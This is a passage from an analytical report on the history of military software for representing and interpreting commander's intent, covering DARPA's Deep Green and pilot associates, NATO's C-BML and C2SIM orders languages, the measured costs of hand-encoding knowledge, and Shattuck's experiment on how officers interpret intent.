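DARPA planned three phases of about a year each, starting in 2008. It gave BAE Systems a $5.2 million contract and SAIC a $6.6 million contract, each to build a complete system. (Defense Industry Daily lists the SAIC award under June 2009, but the contract number and completion date suggest 2008.) Another company was to run two tests in each phase. By the end of the first phase, the software was to analyse three options for each side and report the results in under 30 minutes. By the end of the third phase, it was to do this in three minutes.

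Some of the early work bore little resemblance to brigade operations. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess* describes a part of SAIC's project that used a computer game called Arena War, a free-for-all in which the last survivor wins. The player entered a plan as a list of moves or simple instructions, along with guesses about the opponents, and the program looked ahead for danger. Military units, unlike chess pieces, move continuously and partly out of sight, and the game was a reasonable way to study that difficulty. But every player had the same goal, survival, so the game could not test whether software could correctly interpret what a particular commander wanted. The researchers acknowledged that many problems remained.

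The accounts of Deep Green by AFCEA, Defense Industry Daily and the USC institute date from the planning stage or the early work, and none gives the results of DARPA's tests. On that evidence, Deep Green reached a laboratory demonstration at most. The accounts mention risks that people named beforehand, but they do not document why the programme ended. Lack of a host system was not the cause, since the Army did adopt Command Post of the Future, the headquarters software in which Deep Green was supposed to appear as another icon.

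The Deep Green solicitation listed among its risks that leaders in the field "generally do not want machine-generated courses of action". DARPA designed the system around this reluctance. Humans would supply the options and make the decisions, and automatic generation would at first be limited to clever variations on human plans. Because the system required so little delegation, reluctance to delegate is very unlikely to have ended it, unless commanders did not want its advice either.

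### What case histories can and cannot show

The Pilot's Associate had slow processors, missing methods and no good way to verify its software, all at the same time. Its managers could list these problems but could not tell which would have been enough to stop it alone. If a method of geometric reasoning had been available in 1990, the Air Force might have fielded the system, or it might have refused two years later because nobody could show that the rules were safe. A programme that stops early never meets the later obstacles, so its records will describe many technical problems but contain little about certification or operating budgets, however serious those would have been.

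Who wrote these accounts also affects how reliable they are. Lizza managed the programme he was assessing, Gliatti worked for the laboratory that managed it, and Boeing's press office wrote the releases about the helicopter. They could also judge success by an unusually forgiving standard. Banks and Lizza pointed out that the programme was partly meant to bring about new technology, and by that standard finding the gaps was an achievement. Defense Industry Daily predicted that DARPA could claim success for Deep Green even if only some of its elements were used in current systems.

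Some of the failure may have had nothing to do with intent. Richardson (2001), in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, written under contract to the agency, found that DARPA's radical aims and rapid turnover of managers made products of all kinds harder to hand over to the services. (The Pilot's Associate changed managers at DARPA in 1987, a year after development began.) Measuring how much intent added to the usual difficulty would require knowing how often equally ambitious projects without it reached service. Richardson documented more than 120 successful transitions, but admitted that he had not tried to document all the failures and so could not measure how much any one factor mattered. His evidence for 1991 is better because he took eighteen programmes that DARPA started that year, chosen without regard to success, and recorded whether each had delivered something, failed or was still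 pending.

Richardson counted a product as a success once it entered a major development programme, which is a looser standard than fielding. Boeing said that an experimental unmanned combat aircraft included technology from the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. That might count as a transition by a standard like Richardson's, although no ordinary unit ever flew with the result.

The Strategic Computing Initiative, which funded the fighter's cockpit associate, also paid for expert systems to help the staff of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. Developers installed their hardware near the operational headquarters in 1985 and tested the software on the data that the headquarters itself was receiving. By 1987 the software could do in 90 minutes some tasks that had taken fifteen hours, and Good Science Project reports that the first of the expert systems quickly went into operation, monitoring ships.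 Hand-written rules could therefore work in a military system, and the military would sometimes adopt them. But the naval system had an easier job than the fighter's. It had room for large computers, hours instead of seconds to work, officers to check its output, and no need to infer a pilot's intentions from his hand movements. The comparison can't show how much each of these advantages mattered.

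### How well the records support each explanation

Brittleness has the best documentation, almost all of it from the Pilot's Associate. The programme's managers cited weak methods for handling uncertainty and modelling pilots, and Rouse and Hammer's test exposed gaps in its knowledge base. Some of these faults were plain inability, though. If software can't recognise a manoeuvre in any setting, its performance doesn't drop sharply outside familiar ones. The evidence for brittleness is moderate for the Pilot's Associate and slight for the other two programmes, since the helicopter crews tolerated occasional wrong guesses and Deep Green has no published test results.

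Some evidence suggests that certification was an obstacle to fielding these systems. Two separate reviews of the Pilot's Associate in 1991 identified verification as a problem, and Boeing said in 1999 that its system needed more tests. But no record shows that a developer applied for approval or that an authority refused it. The explanation also fits Deep Green poorly, because planning software in a headquarters does not have to meet flight-safety requirements.

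The helicopter programme offers indirect support for the labour of knowledge engineering as an explanation. The Army committed $80 million in a field with unusually well-defined procedures, yet the simulator version estimated intent for only one task. However, Miller did not say how much of the money went on encoding knowledge, and sensors, displays and flight controls must have taken a large share. The evidence is weakest for reluctance to delegate. The only direct statement of it is a sponsor's summary of what officers wanted, and all three designs let people overrule the software.

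Weak incentives are a poor explanation for the early years of the Pilot's Associate, when the Air Force was enthusiastic and two companies were paying half the cost, but a better one for the helicopter programme. By the autumn of 1999 Boeing had a prototype flying, crews liked working with the software, and a suitable aircraft was already in service, but no one had committed to paying for the remaining tests and for putting the system into the fleet. That looks like a failure of incentives, but the Army may instead have privately concluded that it could never certify the software. Its budget papers and internal reviews from the years after Yuma might show which explanation is right.

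## The adoption record of NATO's machine-readable orders language

The helicopter associate needed only one army to buy it, whereas a common language for orders is worth having only if several armies adopt it. The language's history is therefore a better test of whether weak incentives kept these systems out of service. It also removes some rival explanations, because the language was mainly used to send orders from a headquarters to a simulator. No real troops move if the software misreads an order, the commander gives up no authority over them, and no one has to certify an aircraft. If reluctance to delegate or safety certification were the main obstacle, the language should have been easy to field.

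### From retyped orders to a NATO group

When a headquarters trains with a simulator, its staff write orders in their usual command system. Operators then retype the orders into the simulator and pass the results back as if they were reports from the field. A large exercise needs many of these operators. The US Army's early work on a battle management language, which led to the 2003 prototype, was meant to replace the retyping with a direct link. Later American projects moved the prototype to web services and added air and naval operations.

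For one army with one command system and one simulator, a common language is a bad bargain, since a custom link needs one piece of software and the common language needs two. The advantage appears only as the number of systems grows:

| Command systems | Simulators | Custom links between every pair | Interfaces to a common language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 11 |

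Coalitions are therefore the most likely users. NATO's Modelling and Simulation Group, whose national researchers are funded by their own countries, set up a team called MSG-048 to try the idea between 2006 and 2009. De Reus and de Krom report that eight software systems from five nations exchanged data in the team's 2007 demonstration, which used a brigade-level land scenario. The team then upgraded the systems and added others so that military personnel could plan with real command systems and simulators. This was a sensible next step because the exchange had shown only that messages arrived and that software could parse them, not that a staff would plan any better with them.

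MSG-048 passed its results to the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), which was drafting the Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) standard. SISO relies on volunteers from government, universities and industry, who cannot make a defence ministry pay to build the standard into a command system.

### Fort Leavenworth and the standard of 2014

The next NATO team, MSG-085, ran from 2010 to 2014 with the stated goal of making the technology ready for operational use. Its largest test took place in 2013 at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, where the US Army has its staff college. Participants connected six national command systems and five simulations, as shown in the last row of the table.

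The demonstration was impressive engineering, and it probably belongs between the first two levels of maturity. It used national command systems, some already familiar to soldiers, but developers had prepared the links for the event, and no unit depended on them afterwards. To be ready for operational use, the links would have needed someone to maintain them after the event.

SISO published the C-BML standard in 2014, the year MSG-085 ended, so the participants at Fort Leavenworth had built their interfaces before the standard was final. Some still used a dialect left over from MSG-048. Servers kept the experiment going by translating between that dialect and newer drafts, although the project was meant to create a common language.

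### What the participants learned

Participants mostly recorded lessons about money and scope. One was that national requirements differed. An army training a brigade staff needs orders and reports at a level of detail that would be useless to one controlling a single unmanned aircraft. C-BML's designers tried to cover these differences with one large schema, the file that defines which messages are valid, but the schema became impractical. A developer who needed a few kinds of message had to find them among everything other nations had requested, and a change for one user could mean a new version for everyone.

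New versions were expensive because each command system and simulator had its own interface, usually with its own contractor. Nations refused to pay to update these interfaces at each revision. This refusal is the most direct evidence for the incentive explanation in any of the programmes so far, since the case for the helicopter associate rested on the absence of a buyer. Nations may have refused because too few partners had adopted the language, or because they saw little value in automatic orders even with partners.

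The standard's coverage lends some support to the second reading. It handled basic manoeuvre but not support functions. A brigade's order also has to arrange for fuel, ammunition and repairs, and if the language has no terms for these, operators must enter them by hand or the simulation must ignore them. If a standard covers 60% of an order, the exercise director cannot send home 60% of the operators, because somebody has to understand the whole order to enter the rest correctly. The savings from a partial language can therefore be much smaller than its coverage suggests.

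But filling the gaps would have made the schema even larger, and its size was the other complaint. Adding terms could have satisfied more users, but it would have made the language harder to adopt.

### C2SIM and its status in 2026

SISO responded by starting again with a different structure. The new standard, C2SIM (Command and Control Systems to Simulation Systems Interoperation), merges C-BML with a separate standard for describing the starting position of a scenario. The two had described the same units in different ways, so anyone who used both had to reconcile the descriptions. C2SIM has a small common core that users extend for their own subject. SISO approved it in 2020, together with an extension for land operations.

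This deals quite well with the oversized schema. A developer can implement the core and one extension, and a new extension, such as one for medical evacuation, need not affect anyone else. But two armies with different extensions can fully understand each other only in what the core covers. If most of what they want to say is in the extensions, they again have to negotiate in pairs.

The NATO team MSG-145 worked on C2SIM with SISO, aiming to bring it into operational use. Its developers have also taken it to CWIX, an annual event where NATO countries test whether their systems can work together. George Mason University in Virginia, which had built servers for the earlier experiments, released open-source C2SIM software, including an interface to the commercial simulator VR-Forces. Several countries have connected national command systems in trials. However, getting an interface to work in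 a laboratory copy of a command system does not add it to the version soldiers use.

NATO has assigned the number STANAG 4856 to a standardisation agreement on C2SIM, but the agreement's status in 2026 is uncertain, as is the list of countries that have accepted it. Even if it were in force, it would be limited evidence of adoption, because a STANAG binds only the countries that ratify it, and a country can ratify one years before its units have compliant equipment.

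C2SIM's supporters also hoped that Federated Mission Networking would lead countries to adopt it. Brook, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, recounts that poor connections hampered NATO's multinational force in Afghanistan until it assembled the Afghan Mission Network. Federated Mission Networking aims to have something much better ready on the first day of the next coalition operation. It collects NATO and commercial standards into one framework, and NATO expects all its members, thirty when Brook was writing, to configure their networks accordingly. If C2SIM became a required part of that framework, a country would no longer have to wonder whether its partners would adopt it.

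The common network in Afghanistan is a less encouraging precedent for C2SIM than it looks, because forces there were fighting a war and could not work together properly without one. Without C2SIM, an exercise is more expensive and slower to set up, but people can still run it by retyping the orders.

Use of the language outside training and simulation seems to have remained experimental. Its designers always intended it for robots as well, and researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer FKIE used battle management language to command groups of robots in the early 2010s. There appears to be no public record of ordinary units routinely using C-BML or C2SIM to send orders to real forces. On the available evidence, the language has progressed as far as exercises, about two decades after the first American prototype.

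### What happened to the "why"

Of the five Ws, only the "why" concerns purpose. The grammar by Hieb and Schade had room for intent at two levels. An order began with a section for the commander's intent, and each task that followed could include its own reason.

SISO started with the easier parts of the standard. It planned C-BML in three phases: a data model with message formats, then a formal grammar, then an ontology (a set of formal definitions from which software can draw inferences). Only the first phase was published as a C-BML standard, in 2014. Work on the later ideas moved into C2SIM, which does use an ontology. But an ontology can define units, places and tasks precisely and still represent very little about why a commander wants a bridge.

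Most messages in an exchange of this kind don't need to state a purpose. If a simulated company receives one order and reports its position every minute for two hours, it sends 120 reports whose useful content is who, where and when. Almost all the messages counted as successfully exchanged would then lack a "why".

Even when an order included a reason, the simulator probably did not use it. Simulators of this type move units along routes and calculate the results of fighting, and they can do both without using the order's purpose. In the earlier example of the unit protecting Company C's route, a "why" field could refer to Company C's task by its label. But if Company C takes another road, the simulated unit will shift only if someone has programmed it to look up that task, check whether its own position still helps, and choose a better one.

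One way to test whether the "why" field matters is to send a simulated unit the same order twice, once with the field and once without, and change the situation halfway through each run. If the unit behaves identically both times, the purpose was transmitted but had no effect. The published accounts of the NATO experiments concentrate on whether systems could exchange and execute orders, so we can only estimate indirectly how much of the purpose survived. Probably very little did, beyond a label or a phrase for a human to read.

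C-BML mainly formalized tasks rather than intent, so its slow adoption is weak evidence about how armies would respond to a formal representation of intent. It does show that even formal tasks, the easier part and one that software could already handle, were hard to get into service.

### How far incentives explain the record

Economists say a product has a network effect when its value depends on how many others use it. Suppose ten countries are each considering building an interface that costs 5 units and brings a benefit of 1 unit for every other country that has one. If all ten build it, each gains 9 and pays 5, for a profit of 4. But the first country to build one pays 5 and gains nothing, and a country comes out ahead only if at least six others take part. Each country may therefore reasonably wait, even though all of them would be better off if they all built it. In the 1980s the economists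 Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this kind of delay "excess inertia".

Revisions to the standard make adoption less worthwhile. If the standard changes twice and each update costs 2 units, the total cost rises to 9 and the profit disappears, even if all ten countries adopt it. Between 2009 and 2020 the language had at least three incompatible forms: the MSG-048 dialect, C-BML and C2SIM. A ministry may therefore have had good reason not to update its interface each time.

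These figures are invented, and a network effect can't be the whole explanation, because armed forces do sometimes adopt shared formats. Link 16, the data link that allied aircraft, ships and air-defence units use to exchange tracks, is also useless if only one force has it. The difference is that a pilot who cannot see where friendly aircraft are has an urgent problem, and that the United States was a very large first customer whose allies wanted to connect to it. American researchers backed C-BML for years, but the United States never made a comparable purchase.

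A country with several command systems and simulators could also have adopted C-BML for its own exercises without waiting for others to do so. If such countries mostly kept using custom links or human operators, the benefit must have been modest even for domestic use. The most likely explanation is that the language saved some labour in training, but not enough to justify the cost for most countries alone, and too few countries joined for the coalition benefit to make up the difference.

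Research continued after each project's funding ended because NATO kept setting up new teams, so one of the predictions about weak incentives needs amending. But the people who run command systems did not pay for upkeep. Successive research groups can keep developing a technology for twenty years without any ordinary unit acquiring it.

The evidence does not entirely rule out other explanations. Connecting a simulator to a live command network can require security approval, which is a form of permission, though unrelated to airworthiness. Agreeing on terms for all of a brigade's activities is also a kind of knowledge engineering, and the effort it takes should be counted with the measured effort of hand-encoding. But neither obstacle explains why nations declined to update interfaces they had already built and demonstrated.

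### Translation by learned models

A language model can write the code that converts one format into another, or it can convert each order itself as it arrives. Writing the code is safer because developers can test the finished program against thousands of orders, and the program will treat the same order the same way every time. This approach also reduces the expense that participants complained about, since a revision of the standard would no longer require weeks of a contractor's time.

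In the example of ten countries, cutting the cost of an interface from 5 units to 1 would let a country gain more than it spent with only two partners. But programming is only part of the cost. If testing with partners and getting permission to connect account for 3 of the 5 units, a country would still need four partners to gain more than it spent, even if programming were free. Cheaper programming would therefore reduce the problem of who goes first but not eliminate it.

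Direct conversion by a model is more flexible, since it could read an ordinary written order and produce whatever the simulator accepts, but small error rates add up across an order. If an order has 40 fields and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole order is right only about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). At 99.9% per field, this rises to 96%. A schema will catch a missing unit or a malformed date, but it will accept "destroy" in place of "disrupt" because both are legal values.

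The case for a common language is also weaker if a model can cheaply produce any of the thirty custom links in the Leavenworth case, and countries may not bother to agree on a standard. They would still need to agree on what their terms mean, because software cannot reliably convert one army's "secure" into another's if the armies have never worked out how their usages differ.

A model could pass a commander's full intent paragraph between systems in plain language, which C-BML's fields could not do. A conventional simulator receiving the paragraph would still ignore it.

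## Measured costs of encoding military knowledge by hand

Before a simulator can act on a commander's purpose, somebody has to encode the military knowledge this requires, such as what a flank is and why an open one is dangerous. One of the five explanations is that this work costs too much. Between 1997 and 2004, DARPA funded two programmes whose teams encoded such knowledge and recorded how quickly they did it.

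Measurements of hand encoding usually count axioms, which are statements that a program treats as true. This is a loose measure of effort, because "Iran is a country" counts as one axiom and so does a rule with six conditions that takes an expert all morning to write. A high daily rate may therefore only mean that the statements were easy.

### High-Performance Knowledge Bases

The High-Performance Knowledge Bases project ran for three years, until 1999, with $34 million in funding. DARPA wanted methods for quickly building knowledge bases of about a million axioms, partly by reusing existing ones. It tested the teams on questions they had not seen.

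Two teams of knowledge engineers, led by the companies Teknowledge and SAIC, built systems to answer one set of questions about an invented crisis in which Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz. A typical question was what risks Iran would face in doing so. In June 1998 both systems gave fully correct answers to about 60% of the new questions they attempted. After four days of repairs they reached about 70% on the same questions, but they were back at 60% on a fresh batch. Average scores, which also reflect how many questions a system attempts, held up on the fresh batch, so the repairs probably let the systems attempt more questions without making their answers more reliable.

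*Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000) reports that the knowledge base built by SRI, a research institute on SAIC's team, grew from about 3,000 axioms before the first test to 7,000 after it and 30,000 by the end. The part for the second year's questions had 22,902 axioms, of which 5,360 came from a merged base that several teams had built. If the report's five authors had written the rest, working full time for 220 days, each would have produced about 16 a day. This figure is rough because they spent some of that time building tools, and some of those tools generated axioms. With one template, a person could enter a short line linking economic sanctions to a country's interest in deterring threats, and the software would expand it into full logical rules.

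SRI had hoped to save labour by starting from a general-purpose vocabulary of about 3,000 terms. Most of it came from Cyc, a project that the company Cycorp had been running since the 1980s to encode common sense. The vocabulary covered time and routes completely but had no term for a ballistic missile, and it supplied only about 15% of what SRI needed. SRI's first-year work supplied between 21% and 35% of its second-year work, depending on which statements are counted. New questions still required new axioms after nearly two years of work on a single crisis. Of the axioms that the software used to answer the second year's questions, 29% were written after testing had begun.

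Combining knowledge bases also took manual work. SRI and a Stanford group had both encoded situations in which one party supports another's action, and they had to meet to agree on a single encoding. Chaudhri and colleagues expect merging to cause little trouble in future if everyone builds on the same base. But they observe that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's, which makes a shared base less likely.

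Another of the project's problems, closer to the work of a brigade staff, was to plan how a unit could get past an obstacle such as a destroyed bridge and estimate how long that would take. A team from George Mason University, whose software learned rules from examples that an expert explained to it, expanded its system from 11,841 statements to 20,324 in two weeks. This raised the share of the problem that the system covered from roughly 40% to 80%, and the team believed that coverage could grow without a loss of accuracy. A team from the University of Southern California, the only one to attempt every problem, was less hopeful, because a planner that knows about clearing mines, for instance, has to treat river crossings differently. If this is right, later rules take more work to add than early ones, because their author has more existing rules to check them against.

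For the project's last year, DARPA added the task of critiquing courses of action. Given a sketch and a written statement of a ground plan, the software had to identify the plan's strengths and weaknesses using the Army's own principles. For example, it had to assess whether the main attack had enough force behind it. Writing rules for this requires an understanding of both tactics and formal logic, which few people have.

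### Rapid Knowledge Formation

DARPA's next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, tried to let experts enter their knowledge without knowledge engineers, using software to turn it into logic. SRI's system, SHAKEN, had experts assemble diagrams from a library of ready-made components. Cycorp's system, KRAKEN, at first relied more on forms and guided questions.

*KRAKEN* (Matthews, 2004) describes three annual evaluations of Cycorp's system. In the first year, four experts took several weeks to write three rules, which Cycorp considered mediocre. In the second, two military experts had five days to describe two courses of action and write rules for critiquing them. They entered 489 facts, at about 11 an hour (the target was 10), and wrote ten rules, or one per person per day. This was a clear improvement on the first year, and the rules were also more complicated and worked together.

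The third year's subject was terrain analysis. Cycorp's staff had noticed that the military experts explained their reasoning to one another in flowcharts, so they built a tool that accepted flowcharts as input. Each box contained a question, such as whether vehicles can reach a piece of high ground, and the answer determined which question came next. Three experts, two retired lieutenant colonels and a former Ranger sergeant, entered 40 to 52 assertions an hour. Cycorp's specialists entered 13 to 37, though Matthews concedes that their work may have been subtler.

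The assertions behind this apparent fourfold improvement on the second year were of a different kind, because the tool generated many of them for each box. Together the three experts produced 2,251 assertions in about 48 hours of work. These amounted to 54 boxes and the arrows between them, so each box took nearly an hour, even though the experts had already drawn the flowchart in PowerPoint. They encoded most of one chart, on observation, out of the six they had drafted. Matthews considers their output good enough to go straight into the knowledge base, but according to an appendix to the same report, it needed a good deal of repair. Cycorp's specialists had to merge the three experts' pieces, add a missing box and fix queries that did not work as written.

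One of Matthews's examples shows how easily an error can get into a formal query. An expert wants to find high ground between 0.25 and 18 kilometres from an avenue of approach, and labels the box with that range. The formal query, in the English paraphrase that Matthews prints, specifies high ground at least 18 kilometres away. The error may be in the report and not in the software, but such a query would miss the hills that matter most and still pass a syntax check.

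The third-year measurements cover speed and size, but not how often the software's assessment of new terrain would match an officer's. A buyer therefore could not have used them to judge the value of the 48 hours the experts spent.

### Project Halo

A civilian project better shows what the money buys. In the early 2000s Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, paid three teams to encode the same 70 pages of a chemistry textbook in four months. SRI led one team and used SHAKEN, and the other two were Cycorp and the German company Ontoprise. Vulcan then gave all three teams 100 new questions in the style of the American Advanced Placement exam, which secondary-school pupils take for university credit, and three chemistry professors marked the answers.

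Most of the professors gave each system a little over 40% of the marks for correctness, which is close to an average pupil's result and better than Vulcan had expected. Encoding the knowledge cost about $10,000 per page, or $700,000 per team. Ontoprise's system used 345 axioms to answer questions and another 138 rules to explain the answers, which works out to about $1,450 per axiom or rule.

These conditions were easier than a military project would face. Vulcan had chosen chemistry partly because the selected pages did not require the software to reason about uncertainty or understand diagrams, and brigade planning involves a lot of both. The teams also had two weeks to translate the exam questions into their formal languages by hand, which would be too long for a staff officer with a question about that night's river crossing.

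Even a good textbook did not contain everything the software needed. SRI's team had four chemists rewrite the 70 pages as a 35-page summary of terms and laws before encoding began, and the other teams later said they would use chemists if they did it again. Army manuals probably have the same gaps, since their writers assume readers have some military experience. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the others, but the extra knowledge gave it no measurable advantage.

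All three systems did very badly on a few questions, including one about why chemists can use an approximation in certain calculations and when it would lead to a serious error. The systems apparently lacked knowledge of chemists' approximate methods, including when they stop being reliable. Doctrine has similar limits, and a commander's intent is supposed to help a subordinate recognise them.

### TacAir-Soar

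TacAir-Soar is a rule-based program that flies simulated military aircraft. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began it in 1992 with DARPA funding, and by 1997 it had about 5,200 rules. If ten people worked on it for those five years, each wrote roughly one rule every two days, and the work cost about $10 million, assuming $200,000 per person per year including overheads. The team's size is a guess, but even half that sum would be expensive for knowledge engineering.

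*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and Nielsen, 1998) reports that TacAir-Soar could fly most of the missions that American fixed-wing aircraft fly. In the 1997 Synthetic Theater of War exercise, it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. The paper lists two sites where it was in use by 1998: a Navy laboratory at the Oceana air station and the Air Force's training research laboratory at Mesa, Arizona.

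The Mesa laboratory tried TacAir-Soar alongside human pilots in July 1998, in a week-long exercise called RoadRunner. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, reports more than 200 sorties in five days. Human pilots flew four F-16 simulators, and TacAir-Soar supplied more F-16s to fill out the formations. One trainee who had lost his leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance before a controller noticed. For the first two days, the program shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did. This was a drawback, because the trainees were supposed to be protecting it, and it could not bomb its targets while it was fighting.

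Later that year, a human pilot led a TacAir-Soar wingman by voice. New pilots learned the vocabulary in about five minutes because military aviators already use standard radio phrases. When one of them used the wrong words, the wingman drifted out of sight. The pilot told it to turn to a new heading, but it kept its course and asked him to authenticate himself, as the procedures for that theatre required.

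The rules therefore covered procedure thoroughly. They gave the program a pilot's goals for a given type of mission, such as suppressing air defences or bombing an airfield, but not a particular commander's preferences. A commander who would rather lose the target than the aircraft would have had to express that preference in terms the rules already covered.

### An estimate for a brigade

Halo's cost of $10,000 a page gives a crude estimate of what it would cost to encode the knowledge a brigade's planning software needs. If the relevant doctrine fills 1,000 pages, encoding it would cost $10 million in early-2000s dollars.

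A direct estimate of the labour assumes that a brigade needs 10,000 rules and 100,000 facts about equipment, organisations and terrain types. That is about twice as many rules as TacAir-Soar has, because a brigade has artillery, engineers and supply units as well as manoeuvre forces. The rates below come from the two military experts in KRAKEN's second year, and the calculation treats 10.87 facts an hour as the pair's combined output. It assumes a working year of 220 eight-hour days and adds 50% for merging, testing and repair, which is a guess.

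| Part of the work | Size | Rate | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10,000 | 1 per person per day | 45.5 |
| Facts | 100,000 | 10.87 per hour for two people | 10.5 |
| Merging, testing and repair | half of the above | – | 28.0 |
| Total | – | – | 84.0 |

At $200,000 per person-year, this comes to about $17 million. The two estimates are close, but both depend on guesses about size, and encoding a brigade that needed 50,000 rules would cost several times as much. Spending either sum would not guarantee quality, since Halo cost $10,000 a page and scored less than half the marks in an exam.

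Doctrine also changes. Suppose that the Army issues new manuals every five years, that each edition alters a fifth of the rules and facts, and that an altered one costs as much as a new one. Each edition would then cost $3.4 million. If each of the 2,000 altered rules also requires rechecking four others, at an hour each, the total rises to $4.3 million, or a little under $900,000 a year. The disagreement about river crossings matters here, because with forty rules to recheck instead of four, an edition would cost about $12.5 million, as much as rebuilding most of the knowledge base every five years.

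On the more favourable assumptions, a large army could have paid these sums if the price of encoding doctrine had been the only obstacle. The Army spent $80 million on the helicopter associate, and DARPA spent twice the cost of this hypothetical knowledge base on High-Performance Knowledge Bases alone.

The time needed to enter each plan is harder to dismiss. The two experts needed about 45 hours to enter the facts for two courses of action. At that rate, entering three for comparison would take them about 67 hours. American officers learn to use only a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to their subordinates, so a brigade staff with three days' notice has 24 hours. Three pairs working in parallel, each on one course of action, would finish in about 22 hours and leave the staff less than two hours to use the results. At the third year's rate of about 50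 assertions an hour, one course of action would take five hours, but the two kinds of assertion are probably not comparable.

Encoding intent is part of this recurring work because intent is new in every order. An army can encode its engineers' method of building a bridge once and reuse it, but it cannot encode in advance why a commander will want a particular bridge. Developers now hope language models can read orders as written, and software that could do so would save the most labour here.

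### Why TacAir-Soar was worth its price

Two armed services adopted TacAir-Soar even though it had thousands of hand-written rules and took years to build. The cost of encoding therefore can't by itself explain why formal representations of commander's intent rarely reached the field. That cost has to be compared with how often the buyer can use the result.

TacAir-Soar did well on this comparison. The same rules could fly one aircraft or hundreds, in any exercise, and no aircraft needed a human operator to make its decisions. Entering a mission took little work, because pilots already receive their orders in a standard form and the program accepted changes by simulated radio or data link. Its developers also linked the rules to the doctrine and expert interviews behind them so that evaluators could check the program's behaviour. The links should also have made revision easier, since a maintainer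 could see which rules a new manual affected.

Nielsen and colleagues recall that Air Force headquarters had followed the technology since 1993 and was convinced of its value for training, but a lack of funding prevented any significant effort to bring it to Mesa until 1997, when the headquarters and DARPA's programme both contributed. Nielsen worked for Soar Technology, a company founded to bring the program into military use, and Dennison, a co-author, had been a contractor at the headquarters, so they had reason to emphasise the headquarters' enthusiasm. The missing money was for adapting and installing a program that DARPA had already paid to build, so the training laboratory never had to decide whether 5,200 rules were worth $10 million.

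The program's descendants have lasted. Soar Technology later had a contract to add aircraft behaviours to the Battle Force Tactical Trainer, which Navy crews use aboard ship. The company, now called SoarTech, was still advertising a training product built on TacAir-Soar 25 years after the big exercise (SoarTech, 2022). It planned to combine the product's hand-written reasoning with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A sales sheet is weak evidence of how many units use the product, but the company probably would not keep developing it without some customers.

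Like the machine-readable orders language, TacAir-Soar avoided questions of safety and certification, because it flew only in simulators. Its success shows that armed forces will accept an expensive set of rules if they can use it many times and someone else has paid for most of it, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted the same rules in a real cockpit, even for free.

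## Controlled experiments: how well people and software interpret intent

TacAir-Soar's users could judge it by whether it flew its missions properly. Judging whether software has understood a commander is harder, because only the commander knows the correct answer. A fair test also needs a human score for comparison, since an army has little reason to reject a program for mistakes that its captains make just as often.

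### How often company commanders got it right

Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, published such a score in 2000. He worked with four active-duty battalions (two tank, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry). Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The battalion staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write company orders and brief them back. They thought they were in an order-writing exercise.

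Shattuck's study then introduced two situation reports in which the plan no longer applied. In the first, the companies could not complete their specific mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted from it. In the second, they had completed it easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck judged that the battalion commander's statement gave them enough guidance in both cases. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders then compared the answers.

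In 32 comparisons, the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the company commanders' answers. Three of the 17 were right by luck, because the company commander had misread the available information. Three others differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted, but he accepted them because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

| Standard | Matches out of 32 | Share |
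|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander accepted the answer | 17 | 53% |
| The same, without the three lucky answers | 14 | 44% |
| The same, also without the three that differed substantially | 11 | 34% |

The right row for judging a machine depends on whether it must match the commander's own solution or only stay within the commander's bounds, a distinction Stewart drew. The three generous passes should count if a different but acceptable action would do no harm, but not if neighbouring units are relying on a particular move. The lucky answers are a poor guide to future performance under either standard.

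All these percentages are rough. Even if the 32 comparisons were independent, 17 matches would be compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 69%. They were not independent, because each company commander answered twice and four of them worked from the same statement. A program tested on another 32 cases would need about 25 matches before a standard statistical test could distinguish its match rate from the officers' rate.

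The study had no group that worked without a statement of intent, so it cannot show how much the statement helped. It also did not check whether the battalion commanders would answer the same question the same way twice. If a commander's answer would change within a week, no subordinate could be expected to score 100%, and a score of 53% would be closer to the best achievable.

Shattuck's account of why answers failed is more useful to software designers than the score. The officers who matched their commander's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They also referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Those who failed generally did not refer to the intent statement. Some made tactical errors, such as moving a company that could not finish the move before the enemy struck its flank. Some would not act without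 more information, and others kept to their assigned mission when an unexpected event next to them threatened the larger goal. A few disagreed with their commander about what a term like "delay" meant.

A formal vocabulary could fix the last of these problems, and a program can be relied on to read the whole order. Notation would help much less if the officer or program had a poor grasp of tactics.

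The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for anywhere from one week to 21 months, and those who had served longer did not clearly do better. With only sixteen officers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result counts somewhat against the reasonable belief that time together helps officers fill the gaps in an order.

The back-briefs did not prevent the mismatches either. Every company commander had briefed a plan to the battalion commander, and the disagreements became apparent only when the plan failed. A back-brief that restates the plan is therefore a weak check on intent, whether an officer or a machine gives it. Shattuck proposed a better check. A unit writes three to five situation reports that upset its own plan, records the commander and subordinates separately as they reason aloud about each one, and then compares the recordings.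 The same procedure would work for software, and it needs little more than an order, a few invented setbacks and an hour or two of the commander's time.

### An associate that recognised one task

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the Army's experimental helicopter assistant, had to work out what its crew was already doing, whereas Shattuck's officers had to work out what an absent commander would want in a new situation. Good performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the other.

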